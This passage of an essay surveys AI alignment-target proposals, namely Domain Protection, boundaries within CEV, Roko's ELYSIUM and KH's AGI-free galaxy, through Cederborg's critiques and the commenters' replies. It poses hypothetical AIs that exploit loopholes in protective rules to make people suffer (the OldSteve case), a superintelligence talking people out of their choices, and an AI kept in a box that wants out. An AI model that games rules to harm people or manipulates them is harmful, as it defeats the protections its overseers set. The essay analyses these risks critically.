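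The programmers of a DP machine would have to draw the lines, or write the rule for drawing them. Critch hoped that the machine could find them in the world instead, which would remove one of the main objections to Wallace's plan, that it imposes a few people's judgement on everybody. This may work for skin, but a commenter on the dialogue named miyazono pointed out that boundaries such as property rights and the sovereignty of towns vary widely with culture and local law. Even bodies raise such questions, including when a fetus gets a boundary of its own and how much alcohol a host can serve before it counts as a violation. Domains are clearly closer to property than to skin. Measuring information flow will not settle how much land and energy the Uploaders should get, so the boundary theorists have not solved Wallace's problem of shares, and have mostly avoided it by asking only that nobody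 be harmed.

Wilson classed DP among the plans with immutable rules, but it is not clear whether he or Wallace thought the borders themselves would also be fixed. Critch's boundaries can stretch, open and merge, and he described wars as largely about where the new ones will run. Dalrymple's constraints would apply to one bounded plan at a time, so people could correct a badly drawn boundary before approving the next plan. This is an advantage over a rule meant to last forever, provided that people survive the first mistake.

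The two approaches also differ on consent. Wallace's escape clause would let people say that they refuse the common path. For Critch, a crossing is acceptable if it goes through the other party's decision rule, but a decision rule only describes what a system does, and someone tricked into opening the door has still followed her decision rule. The measures don't detect this kind of case. Words reach a person as perceptions, through her passive boundary, so a superintelligence could talk a Farmer out of leaving with an infiltration of zero. Critch saw the danger, at least informally, and wrote in a later post in the series that an AI must not interfere with people's perceptions or thoughts in a way that reduces their autonomy. That requirement is about right, but it needs an account of autonomy that the two formulas do not supply.

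### Boundaries inside CEV

Boundaries need not replace CEV, since extrapolated humanity might choose them. This possibility came up in the comments on Wei Dai's post *Managing risks while trying to do good*. Dai, a long-standing writer on AI alignment, had argued that altruists cause harm partly because they want to look good and so play down the risks of what they do. Thomas Cederborg, who had found the flaw in the lottery-based version of CEV, objected that this leaves out people who sincerely try to do good, and succeed, but are dangerous because of what they think is good. For example, many people in many cultures have felt that heretics deserve eternal torture. Dai replied that such values may be largely a product of status games rather than what people truly want, but that he would not want to rely on that.

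Cederborg then argued that every version of CEV does what a group wants, and that this is unsafe for the individuals in it. Vladimir Nesov, who had also commented on Critch's first post, replied that humanity's volition need not put the group's values ahead of each person's, because there could be boundaries between individuals and between small groups, with each person or group applying their own values more strongly inside their own boundary. He compared this to private property, homes and countries, and called it a simplistic version of something much more elaborate. Of all the later ideas, this is probably the closest to Wallace's hybrid, in which people start from CEV and can go their own way. Cederborg mentioned in the same exchange that he had followed SL4 since about 2002 or 2003, but neither man mentioned Domain Protection.

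Cederborg did not object to the boundaries themselves, but he wanted the initial dynamic to give each person meaningful influence over whether the machine adopts preferences *about her*. A machine built that way would no longer simply do what a group wants, so in his view it would not be a version of CEV. Nesov used the name more loosely, for whatever turns out to be the right answer to the question CEV was meant to address. He wrote that a target not worth aiming at is not a properly constructed CEV. Cederborg replied with an imaginary designer, John, who defends a bad plan by saying that if it goes wrong, it was never the real plan. Nesov answered that it is a mistake to optimise hard for any formula that people can already write down and debate, and that a sensible process would keep improving its target.

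This is partly a dispute about a word, but the underlying disagreement is the one Wallace and Wilson had in 2005 over whether to guarantee people's protection beforehand or trust the process to produce it. Nesov is right that a target that can't be corrected is dangerous. But the assurance that a proper CEV would have included protection is of little use to the person who needs it, and a process that keeps improving its target still needs some rule about whose objections count in the meantime.

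Cederborg added that in the worst outcome he had imagined for CEV, the machine creates billions of separate places, each run by different criteria and designed to hurt one particular person. This point applies to DP as much as to Nesov's sketch.

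## Separate utopias and the limits of protective rules, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, a writer who posts as Roko proposed in *The Elysium Proposal* that every person have a domain of their own. "Elysium" stands for "Extrapolated voLitions Yielding Separate Individualized Utopias for Mankind". Each person would have a personal Advocate, an AI that represents what that person would want on reflection and builds a utopia to match. Like CEV, the plan extrapolates what people want, but it doesn't merge their wishes, so there is no shared outcome for anyone to reject.

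Roko expected people to negotiate over how much each would get, and thought this would be much easier than resolving most human conflicts directly. A commenter named james oofou doubted there would be any bargaining, because a superintelligence could give everyone the same computing budget. Under Roko's proposal, people could also pool their resources and live together. A few baseline rules would apply everywhere, including "no unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it" and a ban on using a utopia as a weapon. An Advocate could create new people, but only those who would enthusiastically consent to being created.

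### Bob and Steve

Thomas Cederborg replied with a thought experiment in which the Advocates represent their humans perfectly and nobody ever breaks a rule. Bob does not want to hurt anyone and would prefer a world with no heretics and no suffering. But it matters to him that an ethical AI built his utopia, and he believes an ethical AI must punish any heretics who exist. Steve is a heretic, so Bob's Advocate looks for a way to punish him within the rules.

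The Advocate may not torture anyone it creates, but it can create OldSteve, the man Steve would have become in certain circumstances. OldSteve believes he has a moral duty to exist, so he consents enthusiastically. He suffers horribly from causes inside his own mind, so nobody is torturing him. Steve considers OldSteve a version of himself and finds his suffering horrific. The Advocate can make many copies of OldSteve, with slight variations, and keep them alive for a long time.

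Roko could easily add a rule against this trick, but Cederborg argued that an AI much cleverer than the people who wrote the rules will find others that no human could have thought of. He compared this to keeping an AI in a box, and said that if it must stay inside, its builders should not make one that wants to get out.

Roko first answered that the Advocates would be a problem only if they were far more powerful than the AIs that check for aggression. But in Cederborg's example, the checking AIs do their job perfectly and find no violation. Roko then gave a better answer, that humans need not write the rules alone because AIs could help negotiate them when the system starts. Cederborg replied that any negotiation needs a fallback, and that reasonable-sounding fallbacks can favour people who want to hurt others, as the lottery in one version of CEV did. This shows that a safe negotiation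 is hard to design, though not that it is impossible.

A guard that understood the purpose of the rules might also recognise OldSteve as an attack on Steve, however the rules were worded. Cederborg observed that the proposal includes no such AI and no definition of what it would have to prevent. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether anyone can specify a guard that protects Steve's interests, which is much harder than specifying one that applies a list of rules.

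Roko also argued that separation removes most of the need for police, because isolated people have few conflicts and hardly anyone pursues a vendetta on another continent. This is reasonable for human quarrels, which mostly arise from living close together. But distance does not weaken the moral duty that Bob's Advocate is acting on.

### The Cosmic Block

Roko suggested a veto for disputes about what happens in other people's utopias. If one person spends an amount R on a computation, someone else can stop it by giving up the same amount, and the system destroys both amounts. Both sides would lose, so they have a reason to negotiate.

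Cederborg objected that people with modest needs give up almost nothing they need when they use the veto. Suppose everyone has one unit of resources. Ten people can spend nine units to wipe out nine people they dislike, leaving each of the ten a tenth of a unit to live on. A 55 percent majority could use 45 percent of all resources to destroy the minority's 45 percent and keep the remaining 10 percent. Roko answered that the system would have to ban threats, as countries ban protection rackets. But the majority in this example does not need to threaten anyone, because it is using resources it has no other use for.

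Roko also suggested a "Cosmic Block", which would let a person stop some or all other utopias from knowing anything about him except the results of agreed tests, such as whether torture is happening. Cederborg pointed out that OldSteve would pass the torture test, and that Steve would never hear of OldSteve and so could not pay to stop his suffering. Roko then described a stronger block that would prevent Bob's Advocate from knowing that Steve exists and remove Bob's memories of Steve.

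Cederborg replied that Bob's moral duty applies to all heretics, so forgetting one does not remove it. He added that Bob's Advocate could still find Steve through Steve's effects on his family, workplaces and other groups, or through what other Advocates reveal when they discuss who might live together. He also argued that the Advocates could not help design the memory deletion, because the machine would extrapolate them from people who had already lost those memories.

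The deletion would also do harm. To forget Steve completely, people would have to forget every conversation about him. Two friends who once nearly stopped speaking because of Steve would no longer know why, and the machine would have to infer their wishes from an incomplete past.

Roko accepted that Bob's Advocate might create someone who merely resembled Steve, and had earlier admitted having no fully satisfactory solution. The block would probably work well against a personal grudge but does little against a duty to punish a whole class of people. If Steve never learns about OldSteve, philosophers can disagree about whether anyone has harmed Steve, but OldSteve suffers either way.

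### Preferences about other people

Cederborg objected that CEV gives people no say over which preferences about them the machine adopts. The same objection applies to the Advocates, since Steve has no influence over what Bob's Advocate wants for Steve. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg (2025) extended the objection to every "Group AI", any AI that does what a group wants. He examined several ways of combining people's wishes and found that each could give control to someone dangerous.

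One such AI always chooses the option that would beat every other option in a head-to-head vote. If 51 percent of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49 percent, the AI hurts them as much as possible. Another AI rescales everybody's preferences to the same variance and adds them up. This gives enormous power to anyone who cares about exactly one outcome, even though the method looks fair.

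For example, suppose there are N possible outcomes. An ordinary person likes half of them and dislikes the other half, so after rescaling to a standard deviation of 1, the gap between a good outcome and a bad one is 2. A fanatic gives one outcome a score of 1 and all the others 0. The standard deviation of those scores is about 1/√N, so rescaling widens the fanatic's gap to about √N. If N is 10²², the gap is 100 billion, and the fanatic outvotes 50 billion ordinary people.

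Cederborg proves that no Group AI can give people a say over preferences about themselves. The proof uses the example of Dave, who cracks his knuckles and wants to remain someone who enjoys it. Everyone else wants Dave to change, and this is their only disagreement with him. An AI that does what the group wants will therefore alter Dave, which an AI that gave him such a say would not do.

The example shows that the two aims can conflict. It is weaker evidence about actual humans, because Cederborg stipulates that nobody in the group cares about individual autonomy, and many people do. Extrapolated humanity might well protect Dave, but his safety would still depend on what everyone else happened to value, which is Cederborg's complaint.

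An earlier post, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023), had sketched a remedy called MPCEV, which modifies the lottery-based version of CEV. The machine would ignore any preference about a person, say Steve, unless it counts as concern for his well-being or Steve would approve of the machine considering it. People who want to send Steve to hell could then no longer extract concessions by offering him a milder punishment. A reviewer of the post noted that the flaw could arise even among five people sharing out cake and spankings, if one of them is a sadist.

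The protection MPCEV offers depends on what counts as concern. An inquisitor may sincerely believe that pain will save Steve's soul, so the machine needs its own account of well-being. Cederborg thought that any common-sense reading of concern would rule out the worst cases, and he is probably right about torture. The Farmers are a harder case. The Mixers want doctors to treat the sick child because they care about her, so their wish counts even if her parents object. They may also want to treat adult Farmers who would rather be left alone. MPCEV would therefore protect the Farmers much better against hatred than against well-meant interference, which is mostly what Wallace's escape clause would have let them refuse.

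### Does the objection reach Domain Protection?

Wallace's exchange with Wilson leaves open whether residents could run powerful AIs of their own, and whether the machine would give any weight to what people want for outsiders. Cederborg's objection applies to some versions of Domain Protection but largely not to others.

Suppose one superintelligence guards every border, nobody else has anything comparable, and the guard ignores wishes about people in other domains. The programmers may still have written bad rules, as Wilson feared, but no clever AI would be searching those rules for a way to punish Steve.

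Even this guard could be misused if it did whatever residents asked within their own borders. Bob could ask it to create OldSteve inside his domain, and the guard would use its intelligence to help him, even though it has no aim of its own against Steve. It would have to refuse requests aimed at outsiders even when nothing crosses a border, so DP would need something like the MPCEV rule.

If the guard weighs wishes about outsiders, Steve may be worse off than under ELYSIUM, because a machine whose goals include punishing him also controls his border. This could happen in Wallace's hybrid if people begin under CEV and the machine's goals come to reflect the majority's view of heretics before anyone leaves.

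If residents run their own superintelligences, DP becomes much like ELYSIUM with larger plots. A domain full of people like Bob could build an AI that searches for ways to hurt the heretics in a neighboring domain. The programmers could permit only AIs that have no goals concerning outsiders, but the guard would then have to inspect the goals of every powerful AI in every domain, and of any successors they build. DP is therefore safest if residents have no superintelligence of their own. The Farmers would not mind, but the Uploaders might, since minds that run as software could eventually become superintelligences, which the guard would have to forbid.

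### Children and other new residents

Steve could also live in the same domain as Bob, and then a border does not help him unless he can leave. Roko responded to the problem of people too young or too frightened to leave by pointing to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about the Archipelago, an imagined set of self-governing communities under a central government called UniGov. UniGov enforces strict laws on how people raise children. Every child also takes a class in which a UniGov representative describes the other communities and explains whom to ask about opting out.

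A fifteen-year-old in the Farmers' villages might benefit greatly from such a class, but a baby with an infection would not. The Farmers could fairly complain that a visitor who tells every child about the hospitals next door is changing the way of life the domain was meant to protect. That change seems worth accepting, though younger children would still depend on the central laws about medicine.

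Cederborg saw little connection between these schools and his own example. OldSteve accepts his life because the Advocate designed him to, not because he lacks information. A right to leave helps only people who want to go, and whoever designs a domain's new residents can make sure they never want to. Roko raised a milder version of the problem, which is that most people with the resources would fill their utopias with others who rank below them. A ban on creating such people would prevent lives that those people would have enjoyed. Roko thought the neatest line was informed consent, perhaps with a further test of how much of a person's existence is miserable. Only the misery test would rule out creating someone like OldSteve.

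A commenter on *everything is okay*, a short story set in an AI-run utopia, thought the story left out the most important question, which is what restrictions there are on creating descendants. The commenter counted children, digital organisations and nation-states as descendants. The question is at least as important for Domain Protection.

### A galaxy without AI

The more recent *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, by a writer identified as KH, proposes giving people a region of space instead of a utopia. It asks anyone who lets an AI rapidly improve itself ("fooming") to give every living human the option of moving to a galaxy where AIs do nothing except enforce a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence. The migrants would wake on a planet as much like the old Earth as possible. Nothing outside the galaxy could affect it, and its people probably could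 not observe the rest of the universe.

KH says AIs should influence people as little as possible before they choose, so that a superintelligence would not talk the Farmers out of leaving. Ideally, the superintelligence would ask each person as he or she was before such AI existed. Resources are a smaller problem here than in Wallace's plan, at least by KH's estimate of roughly ten reachable galaxies for every person alive. Someone with a thousandth of an equal share would control a hundredth of a galaxy, so 100 such people could together control a galaxy.

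KH puts the chance of such a good outcome below 1 percent. The proposal is mainly a test for people who expect a self-improving AI to treat humanity well, since they should be able to imagine it keeping this promise for trillions of years.

The AIs are to do nothing if the people in the galaxy turn to fascism, run a vast torture operation or are about to kill themselves with engineered pathogens. KH considers letting the AIs act as wardens of a democratic system, but asks what the AIs should do if the residents want to change that system. KH also considers a ban of only 100 or 1,000 years, which would be easier to define because the wording would not have to make sense forever.

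One reader objected that humanity might split into a million or a billion galaxies according to how much contact people wanted with AI, and would lose its unity, and the Mixers would agree. A sealed galaxy protects its residents from Bob's Advocate better than any list of rules could, although Bob can still create OldSteve at home. But sealing it also prevents the residents from leaving. The adults who moved there at least had a choice, whereas a child born later into a cruel community has nobody outside to ask for help.
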